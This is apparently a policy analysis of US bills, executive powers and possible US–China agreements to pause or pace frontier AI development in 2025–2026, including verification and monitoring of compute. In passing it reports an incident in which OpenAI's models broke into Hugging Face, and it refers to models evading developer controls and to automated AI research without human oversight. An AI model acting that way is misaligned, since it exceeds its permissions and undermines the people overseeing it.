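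Self-policing also does not remove the pressure not to slow down alone, which AI company employees had described in July. Each signatory monitors its own models, and if one decides it should stop for three months, it has no assurance under the accord that the other five will stop too. The signatories could use the regular meetings on standards to discuss this, but an agreement there to slow down together would raise the antitrust question that had worried Amodei, and a voluntary accord cannot exempt anyone from antitrust law.

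On the evidence up to early December, the second view describes the accord better. The accord let the administration answer the chief executives without requiring anything of the government, and its drafters could have included a weak, conditional promise to slow down if they had wanted one. The China talks are harder to judge. Their announced content is thin, but a dialogue is the easiest way to test the administration's assumption that China would keep going while America slowed. It could also affect how seriously officials take the danger, since a few real incidents reported through the channel might do more than another open letter to change Trump's mind about the warnings.

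The accord's remark about future laws leaves the accord's own status open. Amodei proposed a set of principles for AI legislation in November, so at least one of the six signatories still considered the question of legislation unsettled.

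## Congress drafts powers to halt or slow development, 2025 and 2026

Six companies promised to police themselves under the White House accord. Some members of Congress wanted the government to be able to stop them, and had started drafting bills a year earlier. Their proposals between September 2025 and December 2026 ranged from mandatory testing to a permanent ban on superintelligence, and none had become law by early December 2026. Most would let the government hold back a model's release, but only a few would slow the development of new models.

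### Testing before release

Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, who had proposed licences for AI developers in 2023, introduced a milder measure on 29 September 2025. Their *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* would give the Energy Department 90 days to set up a testing programme for AI systems trained with more than 10^26 operations. Developers would have to take part and hand over code, training data and model weights on request. A developer that refused could not release its system and would face a fine of at least $1 million a day.

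The bill sets no standard that a system must meet. The department would give the developer a report on the risks it found, and the developer could then release the system no matter how bad the results were. So the government could stop a company only for failing to cooperate.

Many models would also fall below the threshold, including most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026. The energy secretary could propose a new definition, but it would take effect only if Congress passed a joint resolution approving it.

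The bill would also require the department to recommend, within 360 days, a permanent system of federal oversight to follow the tests, including licensing requirements and continuous monitoring of AI hardware. The department would also develop options for preventing or managing superintelligence, including "potential nationalization". Congress would have to pass another law to adopt any of these measures, and the programme would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it.

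MIRI's *The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act* (2025) welcomes the bill as a first step but regrets that developers would not have to disclose anything before they train a model or use it internally. However, the bill counts anyone who takes steps to begin a large training run as a developer. The department could therefore arguably demand information at that stage, but the bill would not let it stop the run.

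### Stopping data-centre construction

On 25 March 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders, a Vermont independent, and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, a New York Democrat, announced a bill that would enact "a reasonable pause to the development of AI", according to *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, 2026).

The *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* would pause the construction and upgrading of AI data centres. The bill defines these as sites that develop or run AI models at scale, or that can draw more than 20 megawatts and have the dense power supply or liquid cooling typical of AI hardware. The Energy Department could inspect sites and issue subpoenas. Existing data centres could keep running, and companies could keep training models in them.

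The moratorium would roughly cap the country's total computing power for AI, without limiting any single model. Since it covers upgrades, a company probably could not replace its old chips with faster ones. But the company could move computing power from serving customers to training, which is the reverse of what Dean and Larsen mean by pacing. It could also use better methods to get more from the same chips. The moratorium would therefore slow frontier development gradually, and perhaps hardly at all in the first year.

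The moratorium would last until Congress passed laws requiring government approval of AI products before release, protecting workers from losing their jobs to AI and sharing the industry's wealth with the public. New data centres would also have to create union jobs and avoid raising electricity bills. Many of these conditions have nothing to do with the dangers of frontier models, so construction could remain halted long after a safety problem had been solved. But a later majority in Congress could repeal the moratorium without meeting any of the conditions.

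Ocasio-Cortez introduced the House version on 24 June with nine cosponsors, according to her office's *Ocasio-Cortez Introduces House Version of the AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026). All nine were Democrats. In March, the Associated Press had judged the proposal unlikely to advance in either chamber (*Ocasio-Cortez and Sanders push bill to impose AI data center moratorium*).

### A ban on superintelligence

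Sanders went much further on 3 September 2026, when he and Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, announced a bill to ban superintelligence permanently and pause "advanced AI development" in the meantime. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) calls Sanders the first prominent American politician to propose an outright ban.

The pause would last until a new cabinet-level agency was running and had set clear rules for reviewing models. Companies that broke the pause or the ban would face a "corporate death penalty", presumably forced dissolution, and individuals could go to prison for up to 20 years. Sanders and Casar's *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* compares these penalties to the existing ones for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. The agency would also supervise the destruction of any superintelligence already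 built.

The AI companies' own promises gave Sanders and Casar a good argument. OpenAI had said it would "halt further development" if its technology went beyond its ability to operate safely, and Meta and Anthropic had made similar commitments, according to *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders. Each company had left itself to judge when that point had come, and Sanders and Casar's legislation would take that decision away from them.

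The Sanders-Casar definition of superintelligence is much too loose for a law with such heavy penalties. It covers any system that can match human cognitive performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", as well as any system able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. Hawley and Blumenthal's earlier definition required a system to work autonomously for long periods, match people in most domains and potentially be able to modify itself in ways that escape human control. Under the Sanders-Casar definition, a prosecutor could argue that some models already on sale are superintelligent. On the day of the announcement, OpenAI released Astra, a model that its president thought might qualify as artificial general intelligence.

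The sponsors' summary also does not specify how advanced a model must be for the pause to apply. The Future of Life Institute's 2023 letter left a similar gap, but unlike the bill, it carried no threat of prison.

The pause would end once the agency wrote its rules, and the president would choose who ran the agency, so a president who disliked the pause could end it sooner by having the agency write weak rules quickly.

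### Kill switches and monitoring

Other members responded more narrowly to the July incident in which OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face. That month, Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced a bill that would require developers to be able to slow, suspend or shut down their models and would let the Department of Homeland Security order emergency action. *House Lawmakers Introduce Bipartisan AI Kill Switch Bill*, from Lieu's office, quotes a supporter as saying that "brakes are the reason cars go fast". Biden's science adviser had made almost the same comparison in 2023.

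A Senate bill from John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, would ensure that companies had a kill switch to stop their models, but would let them decide whether to use it. The ability to stop a model still matters, because a government order to suspend one accomplishes little if its developer cannot shut down every copy.

A third group of members proposed the Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act in response to AI company employees who had asked in July for tools to control the pace of frontier AI development. The bill would direct CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, to track how well AI systems can research and develop their successors, according to the Office of Rep. Whitesides. This would help the government notice when a slowdown was needed, but the bill provides no way to slow development.

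### The Senate talks of September 2026

John Thune, the Republican majority leader, Ted Cruz, who chaired the Commerce Committee, and Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat, were already negotiating a bill when Dario Amodei published his appeal for a slowdown on 12 September. The proposal under discussion would require the most advanced developers to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. The government could block the release of some models it considered unsafe, and a company could challenge the decision in federal court. According to Stan, the senators had not settled how much power the government would have.

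Access to the courts would have addressed one of Anthropic's complaints about the June directive, that the government had not used a transparent process. Amodei wanted a limit on the rate of AI progress, but the senators were not drafting one. Cruz said the work concerned catastrophic biological or nuclear threats, a narrower problem than AI developing too fast for anyone to control.

Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, responded to the week's warnings on 13 September in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (Schiff, 2026). He thought it fair to ask whether Congress was "asleep at the wheel". He welcomed the largest companies' support for regulation and called independent monitors inside them one of the most promising ideas. He wanted a law that would bind every company, whether or not it had volunteered.

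The leaders' talks were in trouble by then. Gold (2026) had reported in *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* that a bill seemed possible within a week. A day later, Gold (2026) described a dispute over how far the bill should go in *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks*. Maria Cantwell of Washington had made her concerns public on 9 September. Klobuchar was the senior Democrat in the negotiations, but Cantwell was the senior Democrat on the Commerce Committee, which was expected to take up the bill, so her doubts were a serious obstacle.

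The senators also disagreed about who should test the models. Klobuchar insisted that developers work with government experts to verify and test them. Without such experts, officials deciding whether to block a release would have to rely on the companies or on people the companies had hired. The draft would also have overridden state AI laws, a step many Democrats opposed.

The approaching November elections also left Congress little time to pass a bill. Cruz had cancelled a committee session on AI before the August recess to concentrate on child safety. Everett and Gold (2026), in *Congress' AI safety window is closing*, reported on 16 September that Congress had essentially run out of time to act before the elections. Kennedy told them that passing an AI bill "would be impossible" before the elections, and probably until the new Congress met. He planned to ask the Senate to pass his kill-switch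 bill by unanimous consent, which any senator can block.

Together, these problems left Thune, Cruz and Klobuchar too little time to settle a dispute about what the government should be able to do, though no single problem was necessarily fatal. Their draft was not among the three main proposals before Congress in December.

### Hazard levels and Anthropic's draft

*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), the alternative associated with Cantwell, treats AI like nuclear materials and dangerous pathogens. National security and health agencies would work with government laboratories to sort models into hazard levels, each with its own required safeguards. The levels would cover weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control, and the agencies would publish them within six months. Independent examiners would work inside the companies, as federal examiners do at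 large banks.

Requiring safeguards by level could restrain AI development without a set cap. A biology laboratory without the right containment is not allowed to work with the most dangerous viruses, and an AI developer might similarly have to wait until it could meet the safeguards for its next model. The effect would depend on how demanding the top level was and on whether developers had to meet the safeguards before training or only before release. The framework also criticises legal protections for military suppliers that can shield AI companies from liability when their models fail, even if the companies should have foreseen the risk.

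Anthropic was meanwhile circulating its own draft bill to lawmakers, and Politico obtained a copy in October. The draft would let the government block a model only if the model posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) adds that the risk had to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's controls. Evaluators registered with the Commerce Department would have 72 hours after an assessment to report such a risk. Companies could pay the evaluators as long as payment did not depend on the results.

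The power is weak because the danger must be "imminent". An evaluator might find that a model could help design a pathogen but have no evidence that anyone was about to use it that way. The company could then argue that the danger was foreseeable but not imminent, and release the model. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, argued that the draft might make dangerous releases legally harder to stop than they already were. In June the Commerce Department had forced two Anthropic models offline without having to prove imminent danger.

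Anthropic had a legitimate reason to want clear limits, since it had been the target of that directive and had never seen detailed evidence. It described the draft as a version of policies it had advocated since June. But the reported terms covered the release and use of models, not the pace of development, a month after the company's chief executive had called for limits on the rate of AI progress. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* that safety advocates were furious and the company promised to revise the draft.

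### The three proposals of December 2026

Representatives Sara Jacobs of California and Don Beyer of Virginia, both Democrats, and Celeste Maloy, a Utah Republican, published an outline of the SAFE AI Act on 19 November. According to Targeted News Service, the draft text followed on 2 December, and Schiff announced his MONITOR Act the next day. Lori Trahan had by then revised her FRONTIER Act. Each bill would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and a system for evaluating advanced models. The table lists the main differences that Hashim and colleagues describe.

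| Proposal | Who tests | What the government could stop |
|---|---|---|
| SAFE AI Act | Government evaluators inside the companies | The release of a model the commerce secretary considers unacceptably dangerous, with emergency orders to halt one |
| MONITOR Act | Independent verification organisations | The release of any advanced model that lacks approval |
| Revised FRONTIER Act | Independent verification organisations | Dangerous models, but without binding federal safety standards |

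Schiff's bill would create a licensing system in which developers need government approval before releasing an advanced model. The government would not have to show that the model was dangerous. Hashim and colleagues think this would in effect formalise what the Trump administration was already doing. The bill would at least replace informal pressure with a legal duty, although Trump's June order expressly disclaimed mandatory licensing.

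Trahan's bill is the least prescriptive of the three. The original version, which she and Jay Obernolte introduced in July, applied to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, according to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026). It required all developers of such models to publish transparency reports and report incidents, and it also required larger companies to have annual independent audits. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a post on LessWrong, calls it "a visibility bill at heart", though it included an emergency power. Because the revised bill has no binding federal standards, officials would have to decide case by case what counts as dangerous, much as the Commerce Department did in June.

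The SAFE AI Act is the strictest, partly because government evaluators would test models before a company used them internally as well as before release, whereas Hawley and Blumenthal's bill would let a company use an untested model in its own laboratory. The SAFE AI Act would also require models to meet government safety standards. Using government evaluators avoids relying on auditors who depend on the companies for business, but the government would need to hire many people whom those companies can pay far more.

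The draft would also make developers liable when their models take unintended actions against other people or companies. Under such a rule, Hugging Face could presumably have sued OpenAI for the July break-in without showing that OpenAI intended it. David Sacks had argued in September that product liability already gave companies a strong reason to be careful, and the draft would make that reason considerably stronger.

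Jacobs said that "no industry gets to police itself," less than two months after Trump had praised AI companies for policing themselves. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), from the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, also mentions civil penalties and describes the emergency power as being for "serious and immediate danger". Maloy argued more modestly that companies should be able to show they had "done their homework" before their systems went into wide use.

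### The SAFE AI Act's limit on growth

One provision of the SAFE AI Act would give CAISI powers that extend beyond individual models. CAISI could require companies to specify and keep to "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities" or bounds "on inputs to the development of frontier models", and to maintain a specified level of "meaningful human oversight". Hashim and colleagues call it the first bill to deal directly with the pace of AI development and with AI systems that help build their successors.

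A bound on capabilities would limit how much better a company's models could become in a given period. For example, if its best model could solve 40% of a set of difficult research problems, the company might have to keep its models below 50% for the next six months. A bound on inputs would limit what goes into making the models, such as the computing power for a training run or, presumably, the amount of research that AI agents do. Either would be a cap that rises over time. A growth rate of zero would amount to a pause, but a company could argue in court that the power to limit growth does not include the power to forbid it.

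Allowing limits on both compute and capability makes sense because the two measures have opposite weaknesses. CAISI could use a compute limit to prevent most overshooting, then tighten it if capabilities still grew too fast.

The requirement for human oversight addresses the worry that AI research might speed up suddenly once it no longer needs people. Hashim and colleagues conclude that CAISI could in effect ban fully automated AI research. But a level of oversight is as hard to define here as in the Shenzhen understanding on military decisions, because a person can approve experiments without examining them.

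Government bounds would also solve a problem that had troubled Amodei. Companies should not need an antitrust waiver to obey a federal limit, because they would not be making an agreement with their competitors. They also would not have to fear losing ground to an American rival by slowing down, as long as CAISI applied comparable bounds to all of them. But equal growth rates would keep the current leaders ahead, an advantage Karpf suspected they were seeking.

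The provision allows but does not require CAISI to set bounds. Because the quoted wording has companies specify the bounds, much of the provision's effect would also depend on whether CAISI could reject a bound that was too generous. Under a president who opposes any slowdown, the agency could approve whatever companies proposed or never ask for proposals.

The SAFE AI Act's biggest weakness is that most of it would take effect only after 18 months, although the commerce secretary would get the emergency powers almost immediately. Even if Congress passed it on the first day of its new session in January 2027 and Trump signed it at once, CAISI could not set a bound until July 2028. In September 2026 Amodei feared that AI agents might be able to take over the internet within 6 to 12 months, well before that date. Trump's term ends in January 2029, so his successor would make most of the decisions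 about using the power.

Some delay is reasonable, because CAISI would have to hire evaluators, write standards and work out how to measure capability growth, and a badly designed limit could do real harm. But companies could start reporting their growth and inputs much sooner, which would give CAISI the data it needs to set sensible bounds. The emergency orders would fill only part of the gap, because they are meant for a dangerous model, not an industry moving too fast. The sponsors were still asking for comments on their draft, so they could shorten the delay.

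### Reciprocal limits with China

None of these proposals appears to include a reciprocal pause or cap with China. The sponsors of the SAFE AI Act did not mention one when they announced their outline, and Hashim and colleagues do not describe one in the three December proposals.

The nearest thing to reciprocity is the data-centre bill's proposed ban on exporting computing hardware for AI data centres to any country without laws comparable to those the bill demands of Congress. Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez believed this would stop a global race. But the ban would begin as soon as the bill became law, before the United States had those laws. Almost every country, including American allies, would probably be subject to the ban at first, while China already faced restrictions on the best American chips. The moratorium at home would continue whatever other countries did. Sanders's list of supporting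 quotations includes statements by Amodei and Demis Hassabis that they would favour a slowdown or a pause if other countries joined, but he did not write that condition into the bill.

Sanders and Casar would make it US policy to seek international agreements against superintelligence and to use export controls for the same purpose. The domestic ban and pause would not depend on reaching those agreements. MIRI had suggested a smaller step for the Hawley-Blumenthal bill, which was to require the Energy Department to recommend how the US government could be sure that other countries were also preventing or managing the development of superintelligence.

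## What legal powers and institutions a reciprocal pause would need

If a president agreed with Beijing to halt frontier AI training, he would have to stop private American companies from doing it, and no federal statute expressly lets him do that. He could stretch an existing law to cover this or ask Congress for a new one. The two governments would also need to settle the agreement's legal form and exactly what it prohibited, and each would need people able to verify the other's compliance.

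In August 2026, a week after AI company employees published their statement on pacing, a dispute arose over whether existing laws are enough. *How to pace the US frontier*, by the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, says the government could require companies to slow down today "with essentially no further preparation". The group concedes that some of its proposals may need Congress, but it doesn't identify a statute that would support the rest. A reader replied on the group's website that no law lets anyone do this, and thought the government would probably turn to the Defense Production Act or the International Emergency Economic Powers Act. The other obvious candidate is export-control law, which the Commerce Department used in June to force two Anthropic models offline.

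### The Defense Production Act

In *Existing authorities for oversight of frontier AI models*, Bullock, Van Arsdale and colleagues (2024) searched federal law for powers to track and license frontier AI. They concluded that existing law could not support a complete system, but ranked the Defense Production Act first among the partial options.

The act plainly lets a president collect information from industry, as Biden did in 2023, and subsidise production. It also lets him make companies fill certain contracts before others, as the government did for ventilators during the Covid-19 pandemic.

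A halt would have to use a different clause, which lets the president "allocate materials, services, and facilities" to promote the national defence. Bullock and colleagues describe two ways to apply it to AI. The Commerce Department could allocate scarce chips only to companies that met its licensing requirements, or it could order those that did not to put other work ahead of dangerous models. To halt all training, the department would have to allocate no chips to it.

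No president has used the allocation power since the end of the Cold War. The reader on the AI Futures site called it a mobilisation tool for making factories produce more, and thought that using it to make data centres produce less would reverse the law's purpose. Bullock and colleagues had rejected a similar argument against Biden's reporting duty, reasoning that safety testing is as much a part of manufacturing as moulding plastic. Their reasoning is a good defence of testing rules but a weaker defence of a halt, because a halt is not a step in making anything.

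Much of the act also expires unless Congress renews it. The 2019 renewal ran to September 2025, so a pause that relied on the allocation power would need later extensions and could lose its legal basis before it ended.

### The emergency economic powers act

The International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 (IEEPA) is the usual basis for American sanctions. A president must first declare a national emergency over an "unusual and extraordinary threat" that comes wholly or substantially from abroad. The president may then block, regulate or prohibit dealings in property in which a foreign country or foreign national has an interest.

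These powers easily cover some AI business. Biden used them in 2023 when he told the Commerce Department to make American cloud companies identify their foreign customers. Bullock and colleagues think a president might also be able to require American laboratories to pass a safety evaluation before selling subscriptions abroad.

IEEPA would be much harder to apply to training inside the United States. If an American company trained its own model on its own chips, the government would have to find a foreign interest in that property, perhaps through the company's foreign shareholders. It would also have to identify a foreign threat, although the fear behind a pause is mostly about what American laboratories might build. A president could declare that the threat was a foreign race to superintelligence, or Chinese theft of American models, but stopping American training would be an indirect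 response to either. IEEPA also exempts "informational materials", and nobody knows whether courts would count model weights among them.

### Export controls

The Commerce Department can require a licence to export any of more than 3,000 kinds of goods, software and data. Showing a controlled item to a foreign national inside the United States counts as an export. The department can also impose a licence requirement immediately, without public comment, by sending a company an "is informed" letter. Nvidia received one in August 2022 about chips for China and Russia.

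However, training a model is not an export, so a company could continue training with American staff if it showed the result to no foreigner. Excluding foreign researchers would be difficult for laboratories that employ many of them, so a licence requirement for unreleased models would probably slow those laboratories, but it would not stop them.

The department could get closer to a halt by using its rule on "U.S. persons", which requires them to get a licence for any work they know may assist certain foreign weapons programmes or the making of biological, chemical or nuclear weapons. Officials might tell a developer that training a model skilled in virology counts as such work. That argument could cover one dangerous model, but officials would have to make it about every frontier model to impose a general halt.

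Developers of open models have a further defence, because the export rules generally exempt published software. In the 1990s, a court struck down export rules against publishing encryption software because they violated free speech. Bullock and colleagues think the government would have a better case for restricting model weights, because weights instruct a computer and nobody can read them as text.

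Section 606(c) of the Communications Act of 1934 lets a president seize or shut down electronic "devices", possibly including servers, in a national emergency. Bullock and colleagues thought a president was unlikely to use it on AI.

### What the tariff ruling changes

All these readings became riskier on 20 February 2026, when six of the Supreme Court's nine justices held in *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* (2026) that IEEPA does not let a president impose tariffs. They reasoned that a power to "regulate" imports does not include a power to tax them.

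The holding does not rule out a halt on training, because a halt is not a tax and "prohibit" is one of the verbs in IEEPA. But the majority also described the act's powers as suited to "sanctioning foreign actors or controlling domestic actors engaged in foreign commerce", and an American company training a model for American customers is neither a foreign actor nor engaged in foreign commerce.

Chief Justice Roberts went further in a part of his opinion that only Justices Gorsuch and Barrett joined. He relied on the major questions doctrine, which requires clear authorisation from Congress before the government exercises a power of vast economic and political significance. He saw no exception for emergencies or foreign affairs, and found it telling that no president had used IEEPA for tariffs in half a century. The Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Rules Against Tariffs Imposed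 Under the International Emergency Economic Powers* (2026) explains that these passages do not bind lower courts, although the reader on the AI Futures site presented them as the Court's holding. But earlier majorities had applied the doctrine to other laws, for example when the Court stopped Biden from cancelling student loans.

A president who used IEEPA to halt domestic training would therefore probably lose in the Supreme Court. Chief Justice Roberts and the two justices who joined him would want clear statutory language granting such a power. Justices Kagan, Sotomayor and Jackson, who decided the tariff case on an ordinary reading of the statute, would find that its text concerns foreign property. Even the three dissenters, who read "regulate" broadly, would have to find a foreign interest.

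The Defense Production Act's wording would support a pause better than IEEPA's. The majority contrasted IEEPA with a trade law that lets the president take such action as he "deems necessary", and the Defense Production Act's allocation clause gives him similar discretion. But Roberts's point about long disuse would count heavily against a president who revived that clause to stop a whole industry.

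The ruling poses little threat to an order like the one in June, because export-control law is a separate statute that is ordinarily used to license exports. But a president who used that statute to stop training inside the United States would again be claiming a new power under an old law.

### Stopping companies in practice

Other readers told the objector that the government had already restricted two companies' models that summer without an AI safety law. One added that Congress can pass emergency bills within days, as it did after the September 2001 attacks. The objector expected a new law to take four to six years to produce an enforceable rule. Even the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, a fast case, took about eight months to pass after Enron collapsed.

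The AI Futures Project is probably right that Washington could briefly pause frontier AI development. Several of the leading companies had asked for a slowdown, and they know that a letter from the Commerce Department can seriously affect their business. But a single company that objected could ask a judge to suspend a pause order. This matters more for a reciprocal pause than for a unilateral one, because China would be pausing its own training in return for an American commitment that one lawsuit could undo.

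An order on weak legal ground might still work as a stopgap until Congress legislates. The AI Futures Project estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if the United States halted, so Congress would have some months to act. A law like the SAFE AI Act, with its express power to limit the growth of capabilities, would provide the kind of clear authorisation Roberts wanted.

### Treaty, executive agreement or matching statements

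A treaty is slow and difficult to put in place because two-thirds of the Senate must approve it. The Senate approved New START, the 2010 nuclear weapons treaty with Russia, eight months after the two presidents signed it. Frontier AI could change a good deal in that time.

The president can make an executive agreement on his own authority without a vote in Congress, and it can take effect when signed. If he wants Congress to approve it, he usually needs 60 votes in the Senate and a majority in the House.

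Matching statements are the fastest option. Each leader announces that his country will stop as long as the other does, and neither needs anyone's approval. President Eisenhower did roughly this in August 1958, when he offered to suspend nuclear tests for a year if the Soviet Union did the same. Both countries had stopped by early November, and the pause lasted without a treaty or inspections until the Soviet Union resumed testing in September 1961.

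That is a fairly encouraging record for an arrangement with so little legal or institutional support. But Eisenhower could keep his promise to suspend nuclear tests without Congress because only his own government was testing American bombs. A president who offered a similar pause in AI development would be making a promise about companies that he may have no power to stop.

The best choice is probably an executive agreement that Congress approves in the same law that forbids the training. It would take fewer votes than a treaty, and legislators would have to debate the promise to pause together with the means of keeping it. A later president could still leave the agreement, but the domestic ban would stand until Congress repealed it. The law would presumably let the ban lapse if China cheated, so whoever had the power to declare that China had cheated could end the pause. If the president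 alone had that power, he could end the pause whenever he wanted.

### Letting companies slow down together

Companies might be willing to slow down before any law required it, but an agreement among them to do so could violate the main antitrust law, the Sherman Act of 1890. The government could prosecute them, and injured customers could sue for triple damages. Good motives are unlikely to excuse such an agreement. In 1978 the Supreme Court refused to consider an engineering society's argument that its ban on competitive bidding protected public safety.

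Dario Amodei's request for an antitrust waiver was therefore reasonable, but he may not need Congress to grant it. Section 708 of the Defense Production Act lets the president approve voluntary agreements among companies to help provide for the national defence. Companies acting under such an agreement have a defence against civil and criminal antitrust suits. Bullock and colleagues list agreements to pause, or to set a common pace for larger training runs, among the possible uses. Section 708 is one of the few parts of the act that do not expire.

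The president would have to sponsor the agreement and find that it served national defence, which is unlikely because he has called the danger a hoax. Membership would also be voluntary. If Meta or xAI stayed out, the other companies would be in the same position as before, and China would have no reason to treat the agreement as an American commitment.

### What to limit

A limit of 10^26 operations would have allowed most of Anthropic's 2026 models, and many used "considerably less", according to the post by backslashN. That is a problem for some proposed treaties, under which countries would publish their research on the assumption that inspectors were watching every cluster large enough to use it. The assumption would be wrong if smaller, unwatched clusters could use the research too.

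Negotiators could set a much lower limit. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes 10^24 operations in a draft agreement written at MIRI. It cites an estimate that the computing power needed for a given capability falls to a third of its previous level each year. At that rate, what takes 10^26 operations today would take 10^24 in a little over four years. The draft would therefore also ban some research into more efficient methods, which is far more intrusive than counting chips.

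Limits on capability avoid this drift but are harder to check. Kaplan wants above all to prevent AI from improving itself without human oversight, and pretraining loss does not show whether people or AI are doing the research. Anthropic has begun to publish figures more relevant to this concern, including how much of its AI research is done by AI and how well people can oversee its agents, but an outsider would have to trust the company's records to use them.

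The AI Futures Project suggests four kinds of limit, starting with the easiest:

1. A temporary pause, under which companies spend all their computing power on serving outside customers.
2. A minimum share for outside customers, such as 70%, and another for safety research that the company publishes, such as 25%.
3. A rule that only models at least nine months old may help with AI research.
4. A ceiling on risk, for example a 1% chance per month of an existential catastrophe, as estimated by independent assessors.

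The group thinks the risk ceiling would be best if a government ran it well, because it would restrain companies only when that made people safer. But it warns that a hostile official could pressure the assessors to punish one company, and bias in a judgement about risk would be hard to prove. A fixed share of computing power is the same for everyone, which is a considerable advantage after a summer in which the government held back two companies' models under unpublished standards.

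A reader objected that the nine-month rule could let capabilities build up while developers learned little about how the newest models behave in real use, and that companies could argue about when training had ended.

For a first agreement with China, a complete halt to training looks more practical than any partial limit. Inspectors would only have to distinguish training from serving customers, not measure how capable a secret model was. Even this may be too optimistic. The AI Futures Project thinks that without preparation, each country might have to switch off most of its AI chips to reassure the other.

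### CAISI and the means of checking

CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, is the natural body to oversee the American side of a pause, but it is in poor shape to do so. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026) described it in November as "tiny", with no permanent leader, and said it had stopped publishing its research. It tests models by agreement with companies and has no power to stop a training run.

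CAISI was also becoming less independent of the White House. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relays a report that three senior CAISI officials would move there and answer to Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had reportedly invited the two men to help manage the centre about six months earlier. By November, CAISI officials had been asked to report informally to a White House office, according to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026).

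Direct access to the White House can be useful, since test results have little effect if no senior official reads them. But Kratsios, who has dismissed existential risk as an ideological fixation, could influence what the testers look for and which results reach the public. The centre's independence matters mainly within the United States, because Congress and the companies would have to rely on its findings, while China would not rely on an American agency in any case.

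In *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?*, Fist, Khan and colleagues (2026) propose a much larger centre, with a budget of at least $84 million a year. Their think tank, the Institute for Progress, had earlier recommended a staff of 184. They want the centre to place staff inside frontier companies and advise senior officials directly, but they consider its autonomy more important than its size. They want to make a targeted slowdown possible if automated research becomes dangerous, but they do not argue that the government should slow AI now.

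Such a slowdown would require much better ways to see what chips are doing. The Institute for Progress describes several in development. Meters in a data centre could record power use, which would indicate whether the chips were training a model. An inspector could rerun a small sample of the work and compare the results. A trusted AI system could examine secret records, report only whether the company had broken the agreement, and then erase its memory. None of these methods is mature, and by an optimistic count barely 50 people in the world work on them.

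The institute wants CAISI and industry to lead a consortium to build and test such tools. It also proposes a contest in which each team runs a small AI cluster under a mock agreement and can win prizes for cheating undetected or for proving that another team cheated. A working prototype cluster might cost tens of millions of dollars, a small sum for the federal government. The institute also wants intelligence agencies to look for undeclared data centres, because meters can't be installed at sites nobody knows about.

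This work can begin before an agreement is reached. The American government started Project Vela, its programme to detect nuclear explosions from a distance, in 1959, four years before the treaty it helped to verify. The institute warns that without similar preparation, pacing "could become a euphemism for pausing", because two governments that cannot verify a precise limit may be left with only a crude one.

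### The MIRI draft, duty by duty

Under the MIRI draft, the United States would need many of these powers and institutions at once. The United States and China would lead a coalition through an Executive Council, where each would have a veto. They would ban training runs above 10^24 operations, and inspectors from both countries would have to approve any run above 10^22. The table groups the main duties by who in Washington could carry them out. An H100 is a common Nvidia AI chip, and 16 of them cost about $500,000 in 2025.

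| Duty | What the president could do alone | What needs Congress | New capacity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop training runs above 10^24 operations | Ask companies to stop, or issue an order that a court might suspend | A clear ban with penalties | Auditors who can see what large clusters are running |
| Let American and Chinese inspectors approve runs above 10^22 | Require reports, if the Defense Production Act's information power is in force | Inspectors' right to enter private sites and refuse approval | Inspectors who can review training code |
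| Keep clusters larger than 16 H100s in monitored facilities | Survey owners and search export and intelligence records | Power to make owners register or move their chips | A chip registry and monitoring equipment |
| Restrict research toward superintelligence | Set conditions on some federal grants and contracts | A ban on private research, which would face a free-speech challenge | Interviews with researchers and protection for whistleblowers |
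| Keep AI chips from countries outside the agreement | Extend existing export controls | Money for enforcement | Better tracking of chips |
| Take part in the Executive Council | Appoint delegates and use the American veto | Money for the American share of the budget | A joint technical body |

The president could put most of the export controls in place without Congress because they apply mainly to foreigners, but nearly all the duties that fall on Americans would need Congress to act.

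The limit on chips would apply not only to frontier companies but also to universities and small firms that own a few servers. It is strict so that nobody could quickly complete a forbidden run on an unmonitored cluster of legal size. Running at full speed, 16 H100s would need about two years to perform 10^24 operations. But the same cluster could reach 10^22 in about a week, so the rule on approvals would depend partly on owners reporting honestly.

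The provision for Chinese inspectors would be the hardest to get through Congress. Under the draft, a Chinese official in an American data centre could stop an American company from starting a training run, after the company had disclosed its code and data. American inspectors would have the same power in China. A company could plausibly argue in court that Congress lacks the power to give a foreign official this authority over a private business.

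Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the political will for their agreement does not exist and suggest starting with transparency and confidence-building. Some of those early steps would need no new law. For example, the Institute for Progress recommends that American officials use their dialogue with China to prepare ways of verifying a future agreement.

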